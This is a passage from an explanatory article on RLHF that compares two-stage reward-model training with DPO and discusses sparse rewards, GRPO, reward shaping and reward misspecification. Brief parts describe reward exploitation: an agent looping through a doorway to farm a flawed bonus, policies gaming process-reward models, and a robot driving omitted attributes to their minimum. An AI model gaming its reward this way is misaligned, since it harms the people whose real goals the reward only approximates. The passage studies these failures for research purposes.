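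A second theorem compares the trained policies. The shortfall of two-stage training with the L0 estimator is at most about √(kd log d/n), while DPO's is at least about d²/n in the worst case. With 32 million comparisons, these bounds are 0.22 and 0.13, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for two-stage training here either. With ten nonzero weights instead of 100, the first bound falls to 0.07, and the theorem does establish an advantage. The worst case is also very unfavourable to DPO, because the vocabulary in the proof is chosen to exploit whatever error DPO has made.

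The task is unusual because the second token is a copy of the first in every response that people compare. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't extend directly to three or more tokens, although they expect the idea to hold for longer responses. This is plausible, because a longer response gives the policy more future tokens to take into account. But the size of the advantage would depend on how the reward, the features and the reference policy interact, and we can't infer it from a two-token example.

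Learning the reward first has no advantage in the simpler *linear bandit* model, which treats the whole response as one choice. The reward and the policy have the same weights in this model, so if one is sparse, the other is too. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat a response this way. Real language models choose one token at a time, so Shi and colleagues have good reason to study that case. The contrast between the two models shows that the advantage comes from having to choose tokens in order, and that a sparse reward alone isn't enough to produce it.

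The example can also be reversed. If the reward's first-token weights were (1.7, 0.2, −0.4, −0.1, 0.5), adding the extra sum would give the policy weights of (2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The reward would then be dense and the policy sparse, so a version of DPO that looked for sparse policies would have the advantage. Shi and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they conclude that the policy is always the more complex target.

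### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They used a separate reward model that scores harmlessness as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They created a weak policy by freezing the first half of the network's layers, and a weak reward model by training only the last layers. They ran each experiment three times.

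The results mostly matched the table of cases. Two-stage training did better than online DPO with the true reward and a weak policy, but worse with a weak reward model and a fully trained policy. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, which the researchers attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. However, in the tests with a strong reward, they gave two-stage training the true reward instead of having it learn one, so those tests show that reinforcement learning can make good use of a correct reward, but not that a limited number of comparisons would produce one.

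Given the true reward and a fully trained policy, two-stage training and DPO can in theory reach the same policy. But two-stage training did better relative to DPO as the researchers raised the reward multiplier from 0.4 to 1 to 4. The sigmoid that converts reward gaps into preference probabilities helps explain this. Reward gaps of 1 and 2 give preferences of 73% and 88%, which are easy to tell apart. Multiplied by 4, the same gaps give 98.2% and 99.97%, so a large error in DPO's implicit reward hardly changes the predicted choices. DPO then gets only a weak signal to correct the error, whereas two-stage training used the reward scores directly.

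The final experiment tested how much data each method needs by training reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpful and safe answers. One set of labels recorded which answer was better, and the other recorded which was safer. With both sets, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward when comparisons were scarce.

Shi and colleagues present this as support for their theorem, but they don't report using a sparsity penalty, and the theorem's advantage applies only to methods that look for sparse rewards. Training may have favoured simple rewards without a penalty, or the cause may be unrelated to sparsity. For example, they used the same learning rate for both methods and did little tuning, whereas Swamy and colleagues used a rate ten times lower for DPO than for their reward models. The test also measured only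 how well each method learned the reward, not whether the better reward model led to a better policy.

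## What do experiments with language models show?

In theory, learning the reward first helps only if real training departs from the ideal in particular ways, so experiments have to show whether it helps in practice. Swamy and colleagues designed theirs to isolate the effect of the reward model. They used a collection of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared, and small language models from the Pythia family. Each model first learned to imitate summaries written by people. Swamy and colleagues then trained it further in two ways:

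1. DPO fitted the policy directly to about 93,000 human comparisons.
2. Two-stage training fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same imitation model with one extra layer. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for the policy to learn from.

The second stage normally uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm, but here it used DPO's formula and settings so that the policies differed only in the pairs they trained on. Swamy and colleagues call this method online DPO. Unlike the online DPO that Shi and colleagues analysed, it collects no new human judgements.

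The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o chose a trained model's summary over one written by a person. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, with a second pass through the data | 52.2% | not given |
| Two-stage, starting from the imitation model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
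| Two-stage, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

When both methods started from the imitation model, two-stage training beat DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes. The test used 600 posts, which gives each figure a sampling error of about 2 points, so the agreement between the two sizes matters more than either gap alone. More surprisingly, the last row shows that a reward model could still improve the DPO policy, even though DPO had already learned from all the human comparisons used to fit that reward model. For the smaller model, the improvement was 9.6 points, compared with only 2.5 from a second pass of DPO.

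GPT-4o's judgements may differ from people's, so a policy could learn to score well with GPT-4o without writing better summaries. Swamy and colleagues therefore also measured, without using GPT-4o, how well the policies fitted the human comparisons while staying close to the reference policy. Two-stage training again improved on DPO.

### Explanations that may not be enough

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations for the gap. The simplest is that a policy learns more from judgements of its own responses. But the reward model makes these judgements, so they add no new information about people's preferences. If they help, it must be for some other reason.

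DPO may also fail to keep the policy close to the reference policy on responses that nobody compared. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three possible responses in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common algorithm for the second stage.) The reference policy chooses A half the time, B half the time and C never, and the only comparison favours A over B. DPO can fit this comparison perfectly with a policy that chooses A 10% of the time and C 90%. Two-stage training can't produce that policy, because the penalty for ever choosing C would be infinite. A real language model gives every text some probability, so this protection is weaker in practice.

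Swamy and colleagues accept that this problem contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. They note that adding an explicit penalty to DPO didn't completely close the gap in earlier work, and that both of their own methods used the same penalty. The second point is weak because DPO's formula restrains the policy mainly on the responses it trains on, and the two methods trained on different responses.

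Another possibility is that extra samples make a good policy easier to find even though they contain no new information. Extra digits similarly make a Sudoku easier, even when it already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of posts for which the policy wrote summaries. Win rates rose by only 0.5 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger. The added samples therefore made little difference, but the original ones may already have been enough to provide the benefit.

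Varied data doesn't seem essential to two-stage training's advantage over DPO, although reward models might make better use of it. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so Swamy and colleagues replaced them with pairs that the imitation model wrote and GPT-4o judged. DPO then reached 56.8%, and two-stage training starting from the DPO policy reached 65.2%.

When it started from the imitation model, however, two-stage training reached only 58.8%, 2 points more than DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because both methods then trained on summaries by the same model and differed mainly in the source of the judgments. But the result is hard to explain by the reward model alone, since both the large gain and the small one involved a reward model. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on summaries written by an already improved policy.

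The remaining explanation, which the experiments supported, is that a separate reward model judges unfamiliar responses better than a policy's implicit reward does. Swamy and colleagues scored how well each kind of reward predicted unseen human choices, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. For the smaller models, the separate reward model scored 0.593 and DPO's implicit reward scored 0.526. An implicit reward trained without a reference policy scored 0.567. The order was the same when they used each reward to pick the best of 25 new summaries. The prediction scores may exaggerate the differences in predictive ability, because they depend on the size of the reward gap between two summaries as well as on which one ranks higher. Swamy and colleagues consider the explanation incomplete because it doesn't account for why the separate reward model should predict better even on familiar kinds of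 summary.

### Searching among policies that suit simple rewards

Their own explanation combines the assumptions that the reward is simpler than the policy and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. If both are true, the first stage finds a fairly simple reward, and the second stage only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search all policies.

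In the 20-by-20 maze, for example, suppose we know the walls and that the reward is 1 for reaching a single unknown goal. There are 400 possible goals, so about 400 policies are worth considering, compared with 4^399 ways of choosing a direction for each of the 399 cells that aren't the goal.

Swamy and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, two-stage training with a restricted set of rewards gives the same policy as fitting the comparisons directly while considering only policies that suit those rewards. The theorem applies if the reward model is simple, but doesn't show that training finds a simple one.

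If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the policy without relying on simplicity. In another version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues trained both methods on various fractions of the comparisons and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. The table above shows a gap of only 6 points for the same two methods on the full data, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size. They infer that DPO would need far more than 93,000 comparisons to catch up. That may be right, but a constant gap only weakly supports the theory that two-stage training needs less data. A more informative experiment would measure how many comparisons DPO needs to match a policy that two-stage training produced from, say, 10,000.

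The explanation also requires summaries to be easier to judge than to write. As evidence that they are, Swamy and colleagues used reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. The reward model's size made almost no difference, whether the policy that wrote the summaries had 1.4 billion or 6.9 billion parameters, but larger policies wrote clearly better summaries.

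A reward model's size is a poor measure of how complex its reward function is, though. Even the smallest reward model had 1.4 billion parameters, enough to represent a very complicated function. The larger reward models may have done no better because they all learned from the same noisy comparisons, not because the reward is simple. Larger policies may write better because they learned more about language before preference training.

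If two-stage training helps because rewards are simpler than policies, it should stop helping when rewards and policies are equally complex. The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from two tests that could have refuted it.

One test shortened the summaries to two words, so that the policy had almost no planning to do. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of two-stage training raised this to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points compared with 9.6 on full-length summaries. Swamy and colleagues had predicted this, but length wasn't the only change. There were no human comparisons of two-word summaries, so GPT-4o wrote the pairs as well as judging them. DPO learned from examples written by a much stronger model, which may have left less for the second stage to add.

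The other test used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many of its words appear in the same order in a human-written reference summary. This reward already contains a good answer, which a policy could copy. DPO scored 0.354, two-stage training 0.352, and a second pass of DPO 0.358. The prediction was right again, but the reward model wasn't given the reference summaries, so it may have been unable to learn the reward. A complicated reward that depended only on the text given to the reward model would be a better test.

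Swamy and colleagues also expect a larger gap on tasks that need more planning, such as long conversations and work by software agents, but they didn't test this.

### Wording as the cause

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, by Razin, Lin and colleagues, gives a different reason why separate reward models often predict preferences better than implicit ones. They argue that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words of a response.

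They first reject the idea that an implicit reward predicts poorly because the policy has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Suppose the reference policy gives correct answers a total probability of one in a billion, and training triples the probability of each correct answer while barely changing the rest. Every correct answer then has a higher implicit reward than every wrong one, so the policy distinguishes them perfectly, even though it produces a correct answer only three times in a billion.

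The experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, the round trips mentioned earlier, is consistent with this argument. An implicit reward distinguished valid trips from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, even though the implicit reward's policy never produced a valid trip. This contradicts part of Swamy and colleagues' reasoning, their suggestion that an implicit reward has to learn something as complex as a generator to fit the comparisons.

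To see how wording could matter instead, suppose a reward is trained only on a comparison in which "Yes" is preferred to "No", then tested on "Certainly" and "Nope". If the network represents "Certainly" much like "Yes", raising a separate reward model's score for one also raises it for the other. With an implicit reward, training makes "Yes" more likely and "No" less likely, but if the representations stay fixed, it doesn't change which of "Certainly" and "Nope" is more likely, so the implicit reward learns nothing about which of them is better.

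Razin and colleagues proved this for one-token responses and fixed representations. With longer responses, training on a good answer can even lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of other words that could take its place.

In a simple experiment, researchers trained a separate reward model and an implicit reward to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The researchers trained the whole network, so the effect doesn't depend on fixed representations. But with only eight responses to learn from, a model could easily memorise their wording.

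They then used larger datasets and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback contains general chat, and RewardMATH contains solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy of each kind of reward.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen examples from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
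| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations of those examples | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Unseen examples from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results fit the wording explanation well, since the implicit reward was nearly perfect on one mathematics collection but little better than guessing on another. The third row shows the opposite pattern. After training on chat, the implicit reward was ten points better than the separate reward model at judging mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain this result, but it means that separate reward models are better at judging only some kinds of unfamiliar responses.

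### How to tell the two explanations apart

Razin and colleagues measured how accurately each reward ranks responses, while Swamy and colleagues were mainly interested in the resulting policies. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty between producing and checking answers could still explain why two-stage training gives better policies. They suggest that reliance on wording could be another cause.

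We could separate the explanations by independently varying whether answers are harder to produce than to check and whether the test answers use words from the training answers. The table shows when a separate reward model should rank answers more accurately under each explanation.

| | Familiar words | New words |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers are harder to produce than to check** | Only if simplicity is the cause | In both cases |
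| **Answers are no harder to produce than to check** | In neither case | Only if wording is the cause |

The Hamiltonian cycle task belongs in the top left cell because all its answers are lists of the same kind of labels. The separate reward model had no advantage on this task, which favours the wording explanation. Two-word summaries with new words would fill the bottom right cell. Swamy and colleagues came close with their two-word experiment, but they reported only win rates and didn't control which words appeared. If a separate reward model clearly ranked summaries with new words better, wording would be the likely cause, while equal performance from the two rewards would favour simplicity.

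Researchers could also train one policy with DPO and another in two stages, then count the valid round trips each produces. The graphs would need to be small enough for the starting model to find a valid trip occasionally. If both methods' rewards ranked trips equally well but two-stage training produced more valid ones, its advantage would have to come from the second stage, not from a more accurate reward.

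The explanations may overlap. A separate reward can have a short description given the network, while the policy has to express the same preference through the probabilities of many words. In that case, learning the reward first works well because of how language models store information, even if the reward isn't simple in itself.

### Comparisons with larger models

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on dialogue and programming tasks, using models with up to 34 billion parameters. PPO did better in every experiment. Until then, DPO had often produced the strongest results on academic benchmarks, even though products such as ChatGPT were trained with PPO. They found that PPO's performance depended heavily on implementation choices such as large batches and a slowly updated reference policy. Some of DPO's earlier success may therefore have been due to poorly configured PPO.

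The best-known result in "Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" is on difficult programming problems. The paper's model solved 22.4% of them when it could submit 10 of its 1,000 attempts at each problem, compared with 16.4% for the larger AlphaCode model. This result provides little evidence about learned reward models, because a computer can score a program by running it.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports smaller differences. The researchers trained models with both methods on the same comparisons, up to about 61,000 from each dataset. On average, PPO was ahead by 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on programming, 2.3 on safety and 3.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions. It was 2.5 points behind on truthfulness. With comparisons from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, only PPO improved on the starting model.

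These experiments show that two-stage training worked better overall, but not why. PPO and DPO use different training formulas, and only PPO trains on new responses, so the reward model is just one of several differences between them. Swamy and colleagues removed more of these differences, but on one main task and with much smaller models. They, Razin and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so we can't tell from their results whether the same explanations hold for the largest models.

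### Training on answers that a program can check

For many mathematics and programming problems, engineers don't need to learn a reward. The language model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with such a reward to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in 2025, and the model's reasoning improved greatly. The rule is short once the correct answer is available, so this is good evidence that a simple reward can produce complicated behaviour. But it doesn't test whether to learn a reward before a policy, because the engineers already had the reward.

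In subjects such as law and chemistry, the same correct answer can take many forms, and a simple program may not recognise them all. Engineers often use a second language model, called a verifier, to decide whether an answer matches the reference answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, propose a method called VeriFree that doesn't need one:

1. The model writes its reasoning for a question.
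2. A program adds the reference answer to the end.
3. The reward is the probability that the model gives to that answer after that reasoning.

Training makes reasoning that leads to a high reward more likely. It also raises the probability of the reference answer, but by a smaller amount when the reasoning leads to a low reward.

If only one answer y* is correct, this gives the same reward on average as checking the model's own answer. After reasoning z about question x, the average reward from checking is

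sum over answers y of π(y|x, z) × (1 if y = y*, otherwise 0) = π(y*|x, z).

For example, suppose that after a piece of reasoning the model would answer correctly 30% of the time. Checking one answer gives a reward of 1 or 0, depending on chance, while VeriFree always gives 0.3, which removes some of the randomness from training.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. They compared VeriFree with training that used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The table gives accuracy on two broad collections of difficult multiple-choice questions.

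| Model and test | Before training | With a verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, MMLU-Pro | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion parameters, MMLU-Pro | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, MMLU-Pro | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, SuperGPQA | 17.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, SuperGPQA | 24.7% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, SuperGPQA | 31.0% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

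VeriFree matched the verifier throughout and scored slightly higher in most results. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the verifier's reward also penalised badly formatted answers and answers of the wrong length.

Two earlier methods also worked without a verifier, but they performed worse than training with one. They used the logarithm of the reference answer's probability in the reward, and they trained the model to give the reference answer however bad its reasoning was. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with seven apples when the correct answer is six. The earlier methods still train the model to answer "six", which may teach it to ignore its reasoning. VeriFree gives such cases little weight.

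VeriFree shows that a separate model for judging answers isn't always necessary. It still uses reinforcement learning with an explicit reward and doesn't learn from comparisons, so it isn't evidence for DPO. It also depends on short reference answers. The researchers kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. In a separate test on mathematics, accepting several equivalent forms of each answer improved results slightly. A good summary of a Reddit post could take thousands of forms, so the probability of any one of them would be a poor measure of quality.

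## Does a sparse reward make the policy harder to train?

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else is easy to write and check. But an agent that never gets anything right receives 0 every time, so the reward doesn't distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones. A reward that is easy to specify or learn can therefore make the second stage, training the policy, harder.

In the five-cell corridor, an agent that moves at random reaches the goal after 20 steps on average. If a step left sends it back to cell 1, it has to go right four times in a row, which takes 30 steps on average. With 20 cells, it takes about a million. The reward function still fits on one line, but the agent learns nothing until it first reaches the goal. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that delayed rewards can slow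 learning exponentially in the worst case.

### When every attempt fails

Engineers often train language models with *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares them. Each attempt gets the score

(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation),

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it scores 3.87 and each failure scores −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero.

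If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.001 and G = 16, this is about 1.6%, so the policy learns nothing about the task from the other 98.4% of groups. A group in which every attempt succeeds is equally uninformative, so *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of an uninformative group as p^G + (1 − p)^G. The table shows the share of groups that are informative.

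| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts needed per success. At p = 0.001, each success takes 1,000 attempts on average, however we divide the attempts into groups.

A group of attempts that all earn the same reward can still change the policy through the penalty for leaving the reference policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a test on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. Because the rewards did not differ, the penalty dominated the updates.

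The problem shrinks once learning starts. In an experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), roughly 90% of groups contained only failures at first, and this share fell as the policy improved. Engineers can also resample uninformative groups or predict which problems to skip, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes. Both methods save computation, but neither helps with a problem the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for first getting the model to solve such problems occasionally, since even an occasional success restores some signal.

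### Mazes, coloured paths and boxes

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 5-billion-parameter video model to solve three kinds of puzzle by generating a video of the solution. In Maze, a path has to reach the goal without crossing a wall. In FlowFree, paths have to connect endpoints of the same colour without overlapping. Sokoban requires pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers first trained the model to imitate 10,000 solution videos for each kind of puzzle, then trained it further using a version of GRPO with groups of 16. The table gives the share of 1,000 new puzzles of each kind that the model solved.

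| Training | Maze | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 5 passes | 66.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Imitation, 10 passes | 69.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 5 passes, then reward for success only | 72.9% | 2.5% | not given |
| 5 passes, then partial credit | 72.2% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

Rewarding only success was enough to train the model on mazes, which it could already solve two thirds of the time. On FlowFree, the same reward achieved nothing in 1,000 training steps. Zhu and colleagues report that it also provided little useful signal on Sokoban, but they give no figure.

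Partial credit for FlowFree is a weighted sum of four scores: 0.35 for leaving the given endpoints intact, 0.30 for connected regions of colour, 0.20 for filling the grid and 0.15 for valid paths between endpoints. For Sokoban, half the reward is for boxes on targets and half for legal moves. The researchers call these rewards dense, but they are as sparse in time as before, because the model still gets only one score, after it has finished the whole video. Partial credit helps because two failed attempts usually get different scores, so the model can learn from a group of failures which attempts were closer.

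The group calculation doesn't fully explain the FlowFree result. If every puzzle had a 2.4% chance of success, about 32% of groups would contain at least one success, which should have been enough for some learning. The successes were probably concentrated on a few easy puzzles. If the model solved 3% of the puzzles four times out of five and never solved the rest, its average would still be 2.4%, but only about 3% of groups would contain a success. Zhu and colleagues don't report success rates for individual puzzles, so this is a guess.

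Partial credit can also change which policy is best. A perfect solution still gets the highest score, but the model may only have imperfect strategies available. Suppose one strategy solves 10% of puzzles, earning 1 on each, and earns 0.3 on the rest, while another solves none but always earns 0.6. The first is better if only success counts. With partial credit, the second is better because the first averages only 0.37.

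### Bonuses along the way

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem, and *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that the guarantee extends to agents built on language models.

This guarantee limits how much shaping can help GRPO. All attempts in a group start from the same problem, so correct shaping adds the same amount to each attempt's total reward, and subtracting the group average removes it. If all the attempts failed before shaping, their totals are still equal afterwards. Shaping can speed up learning only if the algorithm uses the reward for each step, not just the total.

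Methods that use the formula don't always keep the guarantee. *TACO* (2026) rewards a model for using a tool if its answer is better afterwards. This reward is a difference of potentials, but the method only estimates the potential and adjusts the rewards within each group, so the paper presents the theorem as an argument for the design rather than a guarantee. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the differences add up to a bonus for the quality of the finished reasoning. Grześ's condition requires the final potential to be zero, but here it isn't, so two equally correct responses can get different rewards.

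Other bonuses are not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change it. A bonus at every step is riskier because it can reward the agent for taking longer to finish.

*Process rewards* score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They can help a lot when success is rare. For example, a combination lock with 20 dials of ten digits each may take 10^20 attempts to open if the only feedback is whether it opens. If each dial clicks at the right digit, it takes at most 200. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a similar result for simplified language models with one correct response to each prompt. When the starting model is no better than chance, the number of reward checks needed to learn from the final result can grow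 exponentially with the length of the response. If the model can check after each token whether the response is correct so far, the number grows only linearly.

This assumes that the checks are right. In practice, engineers usually train another model to score the steps, and *SHAPE* (2026) points out that the labels are very expensive and policies can exploit the model's mistakes. Exploitation also depends on how the scores are combined. If we add them up, ten mediocre steps worth 0.5 each beat three perfect steps worth 1 each, by 5 to 3. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites research that identifies adding up scores as a main cause of such exploitation, and reports that using the minimum of the future step scores greatly reduces it. In the example, the minimum favours the perfect steps by 1 to 0.5, but neither rule always preserves the best policy.

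### Rewards that are both sparse and informative

Shaping with the value function gives an agent immediate feedback on every move, but it puts a reward in nearly every state. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues looked for a compromise. Their method, ExpRD, keeps the reward at the goal and adds rewards in at most B other states, chosen to maximise

I(R) = −(sum over h, s and a of max(0, δ*(s, a) − δₕ(s, a))).

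Here a is a wrong action in state s, and δ* is how much the agent loses in the long run by taking it under the original reward. δₕ is how much it appears to lose under the new reward R if it counts only the immediate reward and those of the next h steps. So I(R) is zero when a short-sighted agent sees the full loss from every wrong action, and negative when it underestimates some of these losses.

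In the corridor, going left from cells 1, 2 or 3 involves no loss if the agent counts only the immediate reward (h = 0). The actual losses are 0.073, 0.154 and 0.171, so I(R) is −0.398. If we can add a reward in only one more cell, the best choice is a penalty of 0.171 for going left from cell 3, which raises I(R) to −0.227. Shaping with the value function raises it to zero but needs rewards in all four cells.

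ExpRD also requires that any policy that is best under the new reward was already best under the original one. It may still rule out some of the original best policies, whereas potential-based shaping keeps them all. The program adds states one at a time, always picking the one that raises I(R) most.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) tested ExpRD on a seven-by-seven grid divided into four rooms, with a reward of 10 for reaching the far corner and finishing. The table gives its results as the number of episodes an agent needed to reach 95% of the expected reward, averaged over 40 runs.

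| Reward | States with a reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 20,570 |
| Shaping with the value function | 49 | 15 |
| ExpRD, three extra states | 4 | 1,514 |
| ExpRD, five extra states | 6 | 822 |
| Hand-made bonuses in five states | 6 | never |
| ExpRD, using the same five states | 6 | 14,252 |
| Shaping based on the hand-made bonuses | 49 | 146 |

Placing rewards at five well-chosen states made learning 25 times faster. The hand-made reward had a loophole, though it looked sensible. It gave 1 for the right move and −1 for any other at the four doorways and one other square, so, ignoring random slips, an agent could earn 1 every second step by stepping back and forth through a doorway. With the discount factor of 0.95, this is worth 10.3 in total, slightly more than the reward for finishing.

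The last row is the most useful result for a designer. The researchers computed the value function for the flawed hand-made reward and used it as a shaping potential for the original reward. The bonuses that had misled the agent now helped it learn about 140 times faster. They no longer misled it because this kind of shaping can't change which policy is best, even when the potential is wrong.

In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key at one end of a line before going to the other end. It didn't learn under the original reward, but it did when five more states gave rewards, including some for picking up the key.

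However, ExpRD needs the best policy and its value function to design the reward. The experiments show that a few rewards can guide an agent well, but they don't show that a designer could find those rewards for a task nobody has solved. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) later adapted the rewards to what the agent has already learned, but that method also needs a good policy as a target.

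### Why one score is often enough for a language model

In their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) give two reasons why a single score at the end of a response works so well in RLHF. They point out that the algorithm passes the final score back to earlier tokens, so every token gets a training signal, and that human feedback on a whole response is informative and accurate.

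The first reason can't be the whole explanation, because the same algorithm passes back only zeros if every attempt scores zero. Two other facts seem more important. A reward model gives a graded score, so even a group of bad responses has a best and a worst. And the reference policy already writes fairly good responses, so the agent doesn't have to find them by chance.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the second advantage by *coverage*, the largest value of

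π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

over all prompts x and responses y, where π* is the best policy under the penalised objective and π_ref is the reference policy. This is roughly how many responses we must draw from the reference policy before a good one appears. If π* nearly always gives an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, the ratio is about 100. For a policy that chose 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would be about 10^94.

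Foster and colleagues proved that, in their setting, any algorithm needs computation at least on the order of this ratio. Clever exploration can reduce the number of reward scores needed, but it can't reduce the computation below this bound. The penalty limits how large the ratio can get. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy can make a response at most e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

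Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu reach a similar conclusion for rewards that only mark a response as right or wrong. If the starting model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of checks needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. Pretraining therefore replaces much of the exploration, but sparse rewards remain a serious obstacle on tasks that the pretrained model doesn't solve even occasionally.

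### Making a learned reward dense afterwards

DPO avoids this exploration problem because it learns from pairs of responses that people have already compared, and every pair includes a preferred response. In two-stage training, the policy has to find good responses itself, but engineers can use the separate reward model to make the search easier.

Engineers can first learn a reward for finished responses, which people find easiest to judge, and add denser feedback later without collecting more comparisons. Chan and colleagues did this by spreading the final score over the tokens. Engineers can also estimate the value of an unfinished response by completing it several times and averaging the scores. Suppose six of eight completions of a partial proof succeed, but only two of eight succeed after the next step. The estimated value falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so that step gets a reward of −0.5.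 If engineers use these values as potentials and set the final one to zero, the best policy stays the same. But if no completion ever succeeds, every estimate is zero, and so is the added reward for every step.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several systems that produce step rewards without human labels for each step. One of them, PRIME, learns an implicit reward from final results and uses it to score steps. Dense feedback therefore doesn't have to come from a separate reward model. Engineers could also extract token-level rewards from a policy trained with DPO, though these rewards depend on the reference policy because they include the value of what that policy is likely to write next.

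A separate reward model keeps the judgement of the result apart from hints about how to achieve it. If a shaping term slows learning or a process reward favours padding, engineers can replace it and retrain the policy with the same reward model. They can also give different hints to weak and strong policies.

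## What goes wrong when policies are trained on a finished reward model?

Engineers can keep retraining policies on one reward model only if a higher score still means a better result. The score can become misleading if the learned reward is simpler than what people want, because a policy can then raise its score by sacrificing whatever the reward leaves out. It can also mislead if the reward is accurate for the responses people compared but inaccurate for those the trained policy produces.

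### When the reward leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed a robot whose reward covers only some of the things a person values. They assume that:

- The world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them.
- Resources are scarce, so the robot can't keep raising one attribute without eventually lowering another.
- The robot's reward rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and doesn't depend on the rest.
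- The robot keeps changing the world until its reward is as high as possible.

If the world settles into a stable state, every attribute that the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes.

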